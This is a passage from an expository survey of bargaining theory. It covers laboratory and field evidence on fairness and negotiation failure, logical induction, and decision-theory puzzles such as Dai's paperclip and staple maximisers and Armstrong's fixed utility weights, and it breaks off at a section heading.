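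Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, report that 10 to 20 per cent of negotiations in this line of experiments failed, and that many of the failures came from players favouring whichever standard gave them more. If the $20 player holds out for 50 tickets and the $5 player for 80, they would need 130 tickets. The experiments can't show whether such players believed in their standard or merely found it useful, but either way each had a respectable argument for refusing to move.

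### Nash, Kalai and equal gains

Players who aim for equal money violate scale invariance, since a larger prize changes how they divide the tickets. In experimental work from 2020, Noemí Navarro and Róbert Veszteg also found little support for scale invariance and concluded that both classic solutions predict agreements poorly (cited in Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello, *Bargaining Under Liquidity Constraints*, 2023).

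Duffy and colleagues ran an experiment in which buyers and sellers negotiated both how much the seller would produce and how many tokens the buyer would pay. Buyers had enough tokens to pay for the most profitable quantity in only one of the three treatments.

This experiment compared the Nash solution with a proportional solution that Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977, which is the egalitarian rule when both sides have equal weight. It did not test the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, although Steinerberger cites it as evidence that people prefer something closer to that solution.

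A simplified example shows how the predictions differ. Suppose q units of a good are worth 8√q tokens to the buyer and cost the seller q tokens to make. The total gain is largest at 16 units. Under any of the three rules, a buyer with plenty of tokens pays 24 tokens for 16 units, so each side gains 8. Now suppose the buyer has only 10 tokens.

| Rule | Units made | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
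| Proportional, equal weights | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Nash | 5.2 | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 5.3 | 8.5 | 4.7 |

Under the Nash solution, the poor buyer gains slightly more than the rich one did. Because the poor buyer is short of money, he gives up more for each gain to the seller, so the Nash solution shifts less to the seller. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution behaves almost the same way, which is one reason Duffy and colleagues give for leaving it out.

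The agreements implied equal bargaining weights when buyers had enough money, and strongly supported the proportional solution over the Nash solution when buyers were short of money. The second result is, if anything, also evidence against the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. But the experiment cannot distinguish the proportional solution with equal weights from simpler habits, such as splitting the surplus equally. People also do not always insist on equal gains. In a 2019 experiment by Fabio Galeotti and colleagues, pairs chatted online to agree on one of two or three fixed divisions. A substantial proportion chose an unequal division with a larger total over an equal one that was also Pareto efficient.

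### How often people refuse unfair offers

In the ultimatum game, refusals depend heavily on the size of the offer. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students?* describes an experiment with Kenyan farmers and US students, based on data that Joseph Henrich and colleagues published in 2006. Proposers could offer any multiple of 10 per cent of the sum, up to half. The table shows, for each offer, how many responders would accept it and what share of the sum the proposer would keep on average. The last column gives the acceptance rate at which the proposer would keep half the sum on average, the same as from offering an equal split.

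| Offer | Farmers who accept | Proposer expects | Students who accept | Proposer expects | Break-even acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 40% | 96% | 58% | 90% | 54% | 83% |
| 30% | 52% | 36% | 85% | 60% | 71% |
| 20% | 10% | 8% | 65% | 52% | 63% |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 54% | 56% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Among the farmers, a selfish proposer does best by offering 40 per cent, and about half of the farmers offered that. Among the students, the best offer is 30 per cent, which was also the most common. CORE Econ elsewhere gives the farmers' acceptance rate for 40 per cent offers as 89 per cent instead of 96, but 40 per cent is still the best offer at either rate.

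These rates are the nearest human counterpart to probabilistic acceptance, in which a responder accepts an unfair offer just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making it. The last column shows that acceptance rate for each offer, assuming an equal split is fair. The students accept slightly too often, so every offer from 10 to 40 per cent earns their proposers a little more than an equal split would. The farmers also accept offers of 40 per cent too often, but they refuse lower offers far more often than they need to. When a proposer offers a farmer 30 per cent, the pair lose the whole sum almost half the time, although refusing 29 per cent of such offers would be enough to remove the proposer's gain.

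However, the table gives acceptance rates for groups, so it does not show whether any individual student chose at random. When 60 per cent accepted an offer, perhaps those students would always accept it and the rest never would. A proposer who meets a stranger once faces the same odds either way. If the two met repeatedly, the proposer could learn the stranger's fixed minimum and offer exactly that.

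Experimental results do not match models in which responders are selfish and refuse offers by mistake, which *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) compared with the data. In such models, the mistake can last because refusing €1 out of €10 costs a responder only €1, so people may be slow to unlearn it. If refusals were just mistakes, the lowest minimum demands should be the most common, and higher ones should be steadily rarer. Experiments do not show this pattern. For example, if each of the Kenyan farmers had a fixed minimum, it was 30 or 40 per cent of the sum for 86 per cent of them, and none would have accepted 10 per cent.

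Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that an adequate explanation of why people refuse low offers must include some way that refusing benefits them. In one of their models, people who are known to refuse low offers receive better ones. This is Schelling's point about commitment, and it likewise holds only if proposers can find out whom they are dealing with.

Refusing is also less effective when someone else can accept. In another experiment that CORE Econ describes, a proposer faced two responders and needed only one of them to agree. The average accepted offer was 26 per cent of the sum, compared with 43 per cent with one responder.

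No responder in these experiments followed a published acceptance curve, a list of acceptance probabilities that the proposer could read before making an offer. Proposers had to guess the odds from what they knew of their own community. The results therefore don't show whether people would make fairer offers if they saw the curve first, or whether they would believe that a responder would stick to it. A direct test could have a computer make the random draw, so that proposers would have no reason to doubt the stated odds.

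Even the guessed odds vary widely between communities. Rural Missourians playing the same game refused low offers even more often than the Kenyan farmers, and almost every Missourian proposer offered half. In Papua New Guinea, responders commonly refused offers of more than half.

### Private information in the laboratory

Experimenters can test the theory of private information directly because they assign the players' values and so know which trades are worthwhile. In 1989 Roy Radner and Andrew Schotter tested Chatterjee and Samuelson's sealed-offer game, in which the best equilibrium yields 84 per cent of the possible gain if values are uniformly distributed. Camerer and colleagues report that the theory's main predictions hold surprisingly well in this and similar experiments, where each player makes only one offer.

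The theory's predictions are less accurate when people can talk. In 2002, Kathleen Valley and colleagues published a study of bargaining in which both sides had private values and could communicate. Players who talk face to face or exchange messages typically disagree less often than the theory predicts. Larsen writes in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (2020) that these experiments show communication can even take players beyond the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite derived.

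This does not refute their theorem, which assumes that people will lie whenever they gain by it. In Myerson's example, splitting the difference fails because a weak seller gains $15 on average by posing as strong. If he and the buyer both dislike lying enough to give up such gains, they will tell the truth and complete every worthwhile trade. Larsen cites related explanations from a 1998 paper by Max Bazerman and colleagues, including that bargainers may care about each other's payoffs or may be bad at posing as another type. None of these would help two agents who were indifferent to each other and could lie convincingly.

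Camerer and colleagues studied bargaining in which only one side has private information. They recruited 110 people at two Californian universities and divided them into informed and uninformed players. In each of 120 rounds, a new pair had ten seconds to divide a whole-dollar sum from $1 to $6. Each sum was equally likely, and only the informed player knew the amount. The players moved cursors to show how much they thought the uninformed player should get, and they had a deal if their cursors matched for a second and a half. Otherwise both got nothing.

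If every pair always agreed to split the money equally, an informed player with $6 could claim to have $2 and hand over only $1. To remove this temptation, bargaining must fail more often over small sums than over large ones. Camerer and colleagues worked out two equilibria. In one, every deal is an equal split. In the other, the players put efficiency first and split sums of up to $4 equally, but the uninformed player gets only $2 of any larger sum.

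| Sum to divide | Deals if all splits are equal | Deals if efficiency comes first | Deals observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 29% | 40% | 42% |
| $2 | 43% | 60% | 48% |
| $3 | 57% | 80% | 54% |
| $4 | 71% | 100% | 69% |
| $5 | 86% | 100% | 73% |
| $6 | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| Share of all money lost | 24% | 10% | 32% |

For example, in the equal-split equilibrium, an informed player with $6 keeps $3 by being honest. If she claims to have $5, she keeps $3.50 but gets a deal only 86 per cent of the time, so she again expects $3 and has no reason to lie.

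The players reached deals more often when the sum was larger, as in both equilibria. They seemed torn between the two ways of dividing the larger sums. When they agreed on how to split $5 or $6, the uninformed player got $2 in 31 per cent of cases and half in 19 per cent. But the players lost more money than they would have in either equilibrium, and even with $6 to divide they failed to agree about one time in five.

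Some of these failures may be due to the format. More than half of all deals came in the last two seconds, and cursors that first matched after 8.5 seconds were too late to count. The players also could not speak to make promises or explain themselves. In a similar experiment from 1991, Robert Forsythe, John Kennan and Barry Sopher let players communicate freely about a sum with two possible sizes, and the results broadly matched the theory. The ten-second limit therefore probably does not fully explain the rising deal rates, but it may explain the size of the losses.

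### Used cars and eBay

Outside the laboratory, researchers don't assign the buyer's and seller's values, so when the two fail to agree, it is hard to tell whether they missed a good deal. Most field studies assume that they did not, as Larsen points out in *The losses from failed negotiations*. His study uses about 265,000 attempts to sell used cars at six American auction houses between 2007 and 2010. All the buyers were car dealers. About half the cars came from other dealers, and the rest from large institutions such as banks and rental companies.

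Each seller set a secret minimum price before the buyers bid. If the highest bid was below the minimum, the auction house telephoned the seller, who could accept the bid, end the talks or make a counteroffer. After a counteroffer, the two sides could keep exchanging offers by phone.

Larsen uses the auction to estimate what the cars were worth to buyers. Bidding stops when only one bidder remains, so the final price shows how much the second-highest bidder was willing to pay. He uses the distribution of these prices and the number of bidders to calculate how much buyers in general, including the winners, were willing to pay.

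He estimates the sellers' values from their first responses. A seller who accepts a price must value the car at no more than that price, and one who ends the talks must value it at no less. A counteroffer leaves both possibilities open, so his results are ranges. When bidding stopped $1,000 below the price predicted from a car's characteristics, the responses implied that between 56 and 80 per cent of sellers valued the car at less than the bid.

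He also needs to know which buyers and sellers reach a deal. The revelation principle lets him work this out without solving the game for its equilibrium, which would be extremely difficult. Sellers with higher values set higher secret minimums, so he can estimate from the records how much a buyer must value a car to trade with each type of seller. He then compares actual trades with those that would have occurred under full efficiency and under the best feasible mechanism when values are private. The table gives his results for cars sold by dealers.

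| | Probability of trade | Average total gain per negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Full efficiency | 82–87% | $2,442–5,045 |
| Best feasible mechanism | 70–83% | $2,397–5,029 |
| Actual bargaining | 65% | $1,993–3,933 |

Actual bargaining lost 17 to 23 per cent of the possible gain on these cars, and 12 to 20 per cent on cars from large institutions. About 35 per cent of negotiations failed, and in roughly half or more of those, the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. In a 2018 study, Attila Ambrus and colleagues estimated a loss of 14 per cent in ransom negotiations with pirates.

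The limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite identified accounts for very little of the loss. The best feasible mechanism would fall short of full efficiency by only $9 to $59 per negotiation, or less than 3 per cent of the gain, compared with 16 per cent in the standard example with uniform values. The shortfall is smaller here because most sellers value their cars well below what the winning bidder would pay. The best mechanism would still block some worthwhile trades, but mainly ones in which the buyer and the seller value the car almost equally.

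Larsen stresses that the other causes of failure also stem from private information, since many of them might disappear if both sides knew each other's values. His result shows only that private information did not make most of these losses unavoidable. The dealers may have settled into a bad equilibrium, or trading offers by phone may be wasteful however people do it. Or perhaps no practical procedure does better, because the best feasible mechanism requires everyone to know the odds and to understand that honesty is in their interest. The data do not distinguish between these explanations.

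The estimates also rely on assumptions about the market. Larsen assumes that each dealer's value for a car depends on its own customers and stock, so one side's information would not change the car's value to the other. He also assumes that the same equilibrium produced all the negotiations within each group of sellers. He does not explicitly model what happens after talks fail. A seller can offer an unsold car again, so the loss from a failed negotiation may not be permanent.

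Larsen and Anthony Zhang later applied a different method to some of the same records and, according to Larsen, reached similar conclusions about efficiency. This is a useful check on the method but not an independent replication, because the data overlap. The 2021 version of this work, *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information*, focuses on how buyers and sellers share the gains, and finds that they have similar bargaining power on average. The original data are available from NBER, an American economics research organisation, so others can test the assumptions.

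Matthew Backus and colleagues studied a much larger set of negotiations, made up of millions of exchanges between buyers and sellers on eBay. They found that people often propose and accept the midpoint between the two latest offers, a habit that standard bargaining models do not explain. Because they analyzed patterns in the offers without estimating what each item was worth to the buyer and seller, their results can show when talks break down, but not how many of the failed deals would have benefited both sides.

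The person relaying the offers can also affect whether a deal happens. In *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, Larsen, Lu and Zhang examined tens of thousands of used-car negotiations in which an employee of a third-party company relayed offers by phone. The most effective employees were 22 per cent more likely to close a deal than the least effective. They closed more deals by helping the two sides agree faster, not by urging buyers and sellers who disagreed to keep talking.

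## Bargaining over facts that could be computed, from 2010 onward

Two agents can be uncertain even when neither has private information, because neither has worked out what follows from the facts they share. In the water tank example, suppose the millionth digit of pi replaces the coin, so that agent 1 will need the water if the digit is odd and agent 2 will need it if the digit is even. If neither has computed the digit and both treat it like a fair coin, settling now is again worth 50 to each, and waiting is worth 30. However, standard probability theory doesn't allow them to give "the digit is odd" a probability of one half.

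### Putting a price on an unproved statement

By the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as likely as A. Suppose B is a true claim about a digit of pi. Every statement logically implies every true mathematical claim, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies B. An agent that is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of B, whether or not it has done the calculation. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces awareness of this problem back to at least 1950. One could apply the law only to implications that the agent has already proved, but that doesn't tell the agent what to believe about B before it finds a proof.

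Their own answer uses a kind of stock market. Each sentence of a formal language has a share, worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Every day the agent posts a price for each share and must buy or sell at that price, so a price of 50 cents expresses a probability of 50 per cent. A theorem prover slowly publishes new theorems. The agent trades with programs called traders, which place orders based on the history of prices. The time a trader takes to choose its orders on day n can grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

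A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum while its possible profits grow without limit. For example, suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover publishes that theorem on day 100, the trader has risked no more than $50, and from then on it makes 50 cents a day. Garrabrant and colleagues call an agent a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit its prices.

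Traders can profit without knowing which sentences are true. Suppose a trader spends $5 on ten shares in each of two sentences, at 20 and 30 cents a share, and each share pays $1 if its sentence is true. Once the prover shows that at least one of the sentences is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if nobody ever finds out which.

The paper also gives an algorithm for setting such prices. Each day it pools a growing number of traders, limits what each can lose, and searches for prices at which the pool can make almost no profit. Traders' orders must change smoothly as prices change, to ensure that such prices exist. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it at 50 or above would profit at every price. If the trader must shrink its order gradually to zero before switching from buying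 to selling, there is a price at which it doesn't trade.

### Guarantees in the limit

The prices of a logical inductor converge to limits that obey the laws of probability, with every theorem at $1 and every refutable sentence at $0. Other results concern how soon the prices become accurate. If a fast program can generate a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however long the theorem takes to prove. If the digits of pi are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit of pi is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents. The price of "the nth digit is odd" should likewise approach 50 cents, which is what the agents with the water need.

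But these results describe a long list of sentences, while a deal usually depends on one sentence on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable rule can tell an agent how long it must wait for the price of a provable sentence to come within a given distance of $1. With such a rule, a program could determine whether any sentence had a proof by waiting for the stated times and checking the price, which is known to be impossible. The agent also can't tell the algorithm to concentrate on the sentence that matters to the deal. Garrabrant and colleagues call their own account impractical.

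Two bargainers could therefore both be logical inductors and still post very different prices today. If the agents with the water are each nearly sure that the digit favours the other, they won't settle early, just as they wouldn't when they disagreed about the coin. Their prices will eventually agree, but perhaps only once both know the digit and it is too late for an early deal.

Some sentences have neither a proof nor a refutation. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that a market that paid out only on proof would price provability instead of truth. Logical inductors avoid this by valuing shares in every world consistent with the theorems proved so far. The prices of a sentence and its negation can then add up to $1 even if neither share ever pays out. Two bargainers can't copy this in a contract, because a court needs some event to determine whom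 to pay.

### Armstrong's unknown game

Agents who agree on the odds must still decide how to use them. Armstrong (2010), in *If you don't know the name of the game, just tell me*, proposed that they fix an exchange rate between their utilities before they know which bargaining game they will face. In his example, two players can divide €4 as 1 and 3, 2 and 2, or 3 and 1. In a fourth option, one player gets an aircraft carrier and the other gets nothing. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the player who could get the carrier roughly a 50% chance of it, and the other player a 50% chance of €3.

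Now suppose they don't yet know which of them will have the extra option. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, each expects a quarter of a carrier and about 75 cents. If they agree that whoever can have the carrier takes it, each expects half a carrier. This is the timing effect with an ordinary coin, and Armstrong's remedy is to choose a number μ in advance and then maximise

U₁ + μU₂

in every game, where U₁ and U₂ are the players' utilities.

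Armstrong had found nothing like this in the literature, though he had not searched it fully. His result closely resembles the one Myerson proved in 1981, but he also gives a short proof about single plans. The expected payoffs of all the plans the players could make form a convex set. A Pareto efficient plan lies on the edge of this set, and some straight line touches the set there without entering it. The slope of that line gives μ. If the plan failed to maximise U₁ + μU₂ in one of the possible games, the players could change the outcome of that game alone, and the new plan would lie beyond the line, which is impossible. The same reasoning covers several games played in a row if they are independent, but it fails if the prize in one game affects the value of the prize in another, as with a left shoe and a right shoe.

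The players still have to agree on μ, and each will want a value that favours itself. Armstrong accepts that this is a traditional bargaining problem and that his method does not solve it. He suggests using one of the classic solutions, or a currency that both players value.

A commenter, Perplexed, asked why the players should keep the old exchange rate once they know the game. Perplexed argued that people invented fairness so that agents with different purposes could cooperate, and that the players should strike a new bargain if new information calls for one. Otherwise a player may have no reason to cooperate except a promise from "his younger and more ignorant days". Perplexed also compared such promises to lottery tickets that each player prints and trades for the other's. On this view the early deal is an ordinary exchange, but someone must make the holder of the losing ticket pay.

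Another commenter thought two updateless agents would not need a promise. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning what it now knows. Such agents would let the carrier go to whoever could have it, even if they had known from the start who that was.

### Paperclips and staples

Wei Dai (2012), in *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*, asked whether this reasoning still holds when the unknown is a mathematical fact. In Dai's example, one agent cares only about the number of paperclips in the universe, and another only about staples. Omega, an imaginary being that tells the truth, has computed the millionth digit of pi and used it to decide who controls the universe and what the universe can produce.

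| Millionth digit | Agent in control | If it keeps control | If it hands over control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | Paperclip maximiser | 10¹⁰ paperclips | 10²⁰ staples |
| Even | Staple maximiser | 10¹⁰ staples | 10²⁰ paperclips |

Omega tells the paperclip maximiser that the digit is odd, and the paperclip maximiser checks the calculation and gets the same answer. The staple maximiser then asks for control of the universe. Before the paperclip maximiser knew the digit, it would have wanted a deal in which whichever agent won control gave it to the other. That deal offered an even chance of 10²⁰ paperclips, compared with an even chance of 10¹⁰ without it, so the average was ten billion times higher with the deal. But the agents never made the deal, and handing over control now would lose the paperclip maximiser 10¹⁰ paperclips and gain it none.

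Defenders of the staple maximiser's request argue from precommitment. Many of them hold that a good decision theory should lead an agent to do whatever it would have committed to in advance, so that it never needs to make the commitment. On this view, if the paperclip maximiser would have signed the deal, it should act as though it had signed.

*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) makes the argument more concrete by having an agent write its own successor. It uses a related puzzle, counterfactual mugging, in which Omega tosses a coin. Omega asks the agent for $100 on one outcome and gives it $10,000 on the other, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid the $100. In the logical version, a digit of pi replaces the coin. The agent cannot yet compute the digit, and must write a program that will play in its place and can compute it.

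Omega asks for money only if the digit has gone against the agent, so the agent's only decision is whether the program should pay when asked. Choosing "pay" means accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit has one parity and loses $100 if it has the other. At even odds, the bet is worth $4,950. The agent should therefore write a program that pays, even though the program will have proof that the bet is lost. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser that had to write its successor before computing the digit would write one that gives up control. If it would not give up control itself, it would have reason to replace itself with a program that would.

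Under this argument, the agent must keep its original probabilities for mathematical statements, which the post calls a "logical prior". It must still care about worlds in which the digit is even once it has proved that the digit is odd. This is strange because the program that has to pay gives up money over a fact as certain to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

### Nothing left to offer

One commenter on Dai's post thought that the paperclip maximiser should keep everything, because agents who coordinate should use all the knowledge they share, and both agents know that the digit is odd. On this view, the staple maximiser has nothing to offer because an even digit is impossible. If Omega had tossed a coin instead, the other outcome would have been possible and would still count.

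Another participant then asked what this commenter would do if, before anyone had computed the digit, Omega offered to replace the commenter with an agent that would later hand over control. Refusing would give up an even chance of 10²⁰ paperclips. The commenter wavered and finally admitted not knowing the right decision.

The difficulty, as the commenter came to see it, is that the agents face a prisoner's dilemma while neither knows who will win. Each would like to keep control if it wins and receive control if it loses, but both do better if both hand over control than if neither does. Once they know the digit, the winner can choose between 10¹⁰ and nothing, and the loser has no choice to make. Whatever the digit is, learning it leaves the pair with a worse bargain than they could have made before. Similarly, the two farmers could share their risk only until one of them learned that the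 storm would miss him, although he learned this in secret, whereas both agents know the digit.

The deal also depends on what the staple maximiser would have done if it had won. If it would have kept control, the paperclip maximiser had nothing to gain by promising to give up control. An agent can ask what the other would have done if a coin had landed the other way, but the same question about a digit of pi may have no definite answer. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* asked what it would mean for an agent to verify that a digit is even when it is odd, since any correct calculation would show that it is odd.

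One suggested remedy is to compare the lengths of proofs. Suppose "if the digit is even, the agent pays" has a much shorter proof than "if the digit is even, the agent doesn't pay". Omega could then treat the first statement as the true one. Both statements have proofs when the digit is odd, because assuming it is even leads to a contradiction, which implies everything. But a proof that uses the contradiction must first establish that the digit is odd. The remedy therefore works only if computing the digit is harder than seeing how the agent's program behaves. A critic asked why an agent should lose the money merely because a digit had turned out to be easy to compute. One answer was that an agent would never have made such a deal about an easy fact.

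How Omega chose the fact may also matter. One commenter suggested that the agents should cooperate if Omega picks one of the first 84 digits of pi at random and checks whether it is odd. The uncertainty then comes from an ordinary random draw, and either agent could have won. If Omega deliberately searched for an odd digit, the paperclip maximiser was always going to win. Dai does not specify which of these happened, so some of the deal's appeal may come from imagining that Omega chose the digit at random.

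### How much ignorance to pretend

Dai saw a further problem with honouring the deal. If the paperclip maximiser should act as though it didn't know the millionth digit of pi, perhaps it should also act as though it didn't know the first digit, or that 1 + 1 = 2.

A commenter proposed going back to the first moment at which the agent could have committed itself. For an AI system, this would be when its programmers chose its decision procedure. If they knew the first digit of pi but not the millionth, the system should honour deals about the millionth digit only. The rationale for this cut-off is that before that moment there was nobody to make the deal. But two systems may have different cut-offs. If only the paperclip maximiser's programmers knew the digit, the staple maximiser will think the two have a deal and the paperclip maximiser will not.

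Whether the deal is worth accepting also depends on the size of the payoffs. Suppose the paperclip maximiser initially gives probability p to the digit being odd. It expects 10²⁰(1 − p) paperclips with the deal and 10¹⁰p without it, so the deal is better unless the chance that the digit is even is below about one in ten billion. An agent that has computed the digit to be odd, but has not yet heard who has control, might allow a one in a billion chance that its computer made an error. It would still expect about 10¹¹ paperclips with the deal and 10¹⁰ without it. With payoffs this unequal, a very small real doubt is enough to make the deal worthwhile, so the agent hardly needs to pretend to be ignorant. If the deal offered only 2 × 10¹⁰ paperclips instead of 10²⁰, the agent would have to think an even digit had more than a one in three chance.

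### Two people choosing an AI's goals

In Dai's practical example, two people are building an AI system together and want different things from it. They don't know how capable it will be, or how efficiently it will pursue each of their goals. They could fix the weights on their utility functions now, or program both functions into the system and let it bargain for them once it knows more.

Suppose Anna and Ben expect the system to have 100 units of computing power. Each unit can be used for either person's goal, and will produce 10 units of utility if used for one of them but only 1 if used for the other. They could work out whose goal the system serves better by analysing the design, but they haven't, and they consider both answers equally likely. If they fix equal weights now, the system will put all its power into the goal it serves better, so each of them expects 500. If they let it apply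 the Nash solution later, it will split its power equally. One of them will get 500 and the other 50, so each expects 275.

Fixing the weights is better here even if their odds are far from right. If Anna assigns probability q to the case that favours her, she expects 1,000q from equal weights and 50 + 450q from waiting, so she prefers equal weights as long as q is above 1/11. This tolerance for error is useful because logical induction guarantees so little about an agent's odds on any given day.

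But Anna and Ben may also have overlooked a case. Suppose each unit of computing power turns out to produce 5 for Anna or 5.1 for Ben. With equal weights, the system gives Ben 510 and Anna nothing. An equal split would have given Anna 250 and Ben 255, so Anna loses 250 while the combined total rises by 5. Dai was warning about this kind of result when he said that the weights may look wrong once everyone knows what the system can achieve.

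This is an argument for waiting, and one participant in the discussion applied it to a single person with conflicting values, who might merge them into one weighted average or keep them separate until more facts are known. One reply was that keeping them separate is the safe default, since one shouldn't discard information without knowing that it is irrelevant. In Anna and Ben's case, however, waiting would leave each of them 225 worse off on average.

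They could instead write a contingent contract, in which the system computes the facts and then applies terms that Anna and Ben chose beforehand. For example, the system could put all its power into one goal if the difference in efficiency is large, and split its power if it is small. In the case of 5 and 5.1, the split would lower their combined payoff by only 5. Anna and Ben would have to decide in advance what counts as a small difference, and make sure neither could change the terms later.

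Dai's other possibility is that they wait, learn the facts and then bargain as though they didn't know them. This would give the same result as early weights, but whoever the facts disfavour would have to go along with the pretence. If Anna knows that the system is much better at Ben's goal, going along means giving up the 50 she could get by bargaining openly.

### When only one side has done the computation

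So far, either both agents have known the answer or neither has. If only one has computed it, an offer can reveal something about the answer.

Suppose Ben offers Anna a bet on a digit of pi that she hasn't computed. She wins $110 if it is even and loses $100 if it is odd. If she thinks even and odd are equally likely, the bet is worth $5 to her. But if Ben has already computed the digit, he will offer the bet only if it is odd. Suppose Anna thinks there is a one in five chance that he has computed it, and that he would offer the bet regardless if he hadn't. His offer then lowers her probability of an even digit from 50 per cent to about 44, and her expected loss is about $7. She should refuse, though the bet would have been worth taking if neither of them knew the digit. Perplexed made a similar point in a comment on Armstrong's post, saying that an agent is harmed by what the other side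 knows, not by what it knows itself.

This resembles the used-car market, where sellers are also most willing to sell the cars that buyers should least want. But a used car's owner may be unable to prove that it is sound, while a mathematician can publish a proof. If the bet is about whether a 400-digit number is prime, and Ben has found two smaller numbers that multiply to give it, Anna can check them almost instantly. If the bet is about a digit of pi, she may have to repeat the whole calculation.

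Once a proof is shared, both sides know the answer and can no longer bet on it or insure against it. Ben will therefore want to share a proof only when it helps him. Suppose he has worked out which of their goals the AI system will serve better, and Anna knows that he has. If the system will be better at her goal, equal weights would leave him with nothing, so he will show her the proof and get 50 from the Nash solution. If it will be better at his goal, he will keep quiet and propose equal weights. Anna can predict this, so she treats his silence as evidence that the system will be better at his goal, and refuses. They lose the early deal, which was worth 500 to each of them when neither knew the answer, even though Anna has computed nothing.

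Ben would have done better to stay ignorant and convince Anna that he had. That may be difficult, because it is harder to show that one hasn't done a calculation than to show that one has, which only takes a proof. Agents who foresee this may also hurry to sign, or to commit unilaterally, before the other side finishes computing, which is one way to start a commitment race.

### Reaching a compromise without talking

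In Dai's problem, no contract forces the winner to pay, and the loser can do nothing for the winner in return. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) studies a case in which agents can't even exchange offers. The universe may be so large that it contains many agents who reason much as humans do but live too far away to affect them. Some of these agents may care about what happens elsewhere and have goals that others could advance while giving up little. If an agent's decision to help others is evidence that similar agents will decide the same way, some decision theories recommend helping, even though this can't cause the others to help in return.

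Without communication, the agents have to arrive at the same compromise independently. Treutlein shows that to reach a Pareto efficient outcome, all cooperating agents must maximise the same weighted sum of utilities, the condition that Armstrong found for unknown games. Treutlein rejects setting the weights by rescaling everyone's utilities so that they vary equally, because this can leave an agent worse off than with no compromise. He suggests the Nash solution as a possible Schelling point, an option that agents choose because they expect others to choose it.

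In his model, agents know their own type, which includes their goals and circumstances, and have only probabilities for everyone else's. When there are many agents, what one does for itself hardly matters compared with what all the others do. A compromise therefore benefits an agent if

(chance that another agent is of a different type) × (help from such an agent)

is greater than

(chance that another agent is of its own type) × (what such an agent gives up).

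Suppose there are two types of agent, each with its own goal, and every agent has one unit of resources. Spending r on a goal yields √r for every agent that has that goal. If each agent thinks another is equally likely to be of either type, then under the Nash solution everyone spends half of their resources on the other goal and expects a gain of 41 per cent. If each thinks the chance that another agent has the other goal is one in four, they spend a tenth of their resources on it and gain about 5 per cent. If the chance is one in ten, they spend about 1 per cent and gain 0.6 per cent. The gain falls quickly because agents who doubt that the other type exists give less and attach less weight to what they might receive. With logarithmic returns, the gain falls more slowly.

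So these agents miss gains when each believes that the others are mostly like itself, just as the bargainers over water miss a deal when each thinks the digit favours the other. In Treutlein's model, agents' beliefs differ only because each knows its own type. He leaves the case where agents start from different probabilities to future work.

The model permits many compromises. Treutlein uses dependency equilibria, in which each agent's action is the best one given what that action indicates about the others. He proves that any outcome better for everyone than an ordinary equilibrium can be a dependency equilibrium. The Nash solution therefore qualifies, but this gives the agents no reason to prefer it to other compromises. The disagreement outcome is also unclear, because there are no talks to break down. Treutlein considers an outcome in which each agent pursues only its own goals and another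 in which agents choose actions to improve their bargaining position. With either, the Nash solution can be unstable, because a smaller group may do better by making its own compromise.

### Updateless agents after 2012

Dai's question recurs in forum posts from 2013 and 2016 about how an agent might represent a logical prior. One candidate is the set of probabilities that a logical inductor assigns on a particular day, which the agent could record and use to judge all later deals. But the agent would have to choose the day, which raises Dai's question about 1 + 1 = 2 again. Probabilities from an early day might also be poor, because logical induction's guarantees concern the long run.

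*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) lists strong trust in their own reasoning among the properties of logical inductors, which learn to rely on their later beliefs. An updateless paperclip maximiser could share this trust. It would fully accept its later conclusion that the digit is odd, and still hand over control because its policy was based on the odds it gave before reaching that conclusion. Logical induction is a theory of beliefs and does not cover how the agent chooses its policy.

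Dai's deal depends on what the staple maximiser would have done if the digit had been even, and a logical inductor may also be unable to answer that question. *Logical Induction* lists questions of this kind as an open problem. In 1993, a mathematician could have reasoned sensibly about what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. After the proof in 1994, anything could be derived from its falsehood, including that 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues expect a logical inductor to give reasonable answers before a proof arrives, but they cannot guarantee it. They add that such questions may be central to decision-making, because a deterministic agent comparing its options has to consider actions that, as a matter of logic, it will not take.

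In 2026 researchers still had no settled account of logical uncertainty. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, discusses how an agent should assign "something like probabilities" to unproved statements and presents logical induction as one answer. It contrasts this with programs that act only on what they can prove about each other within a fixed budget. Such a program distinguishes proved statements from unproved ones but cannot represent a 50% chance, so it could not weigh an early deal over the water against waiting.

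## Agents with different ideas of fairness, 2013 to 2022

Two agents can agree on every fact, know each other's payoffs, and want only a fair deal, yet still get nothing because they disagree about what is fair. In one example, agent 1 insisted on the Nash solution, (1, 0.5), and agent 2 insisted on the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, (2/3, 2/3). Neither can safely concede, because an agent known to accept unfair offers will receive more of them.

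### Yudkowsky's rule

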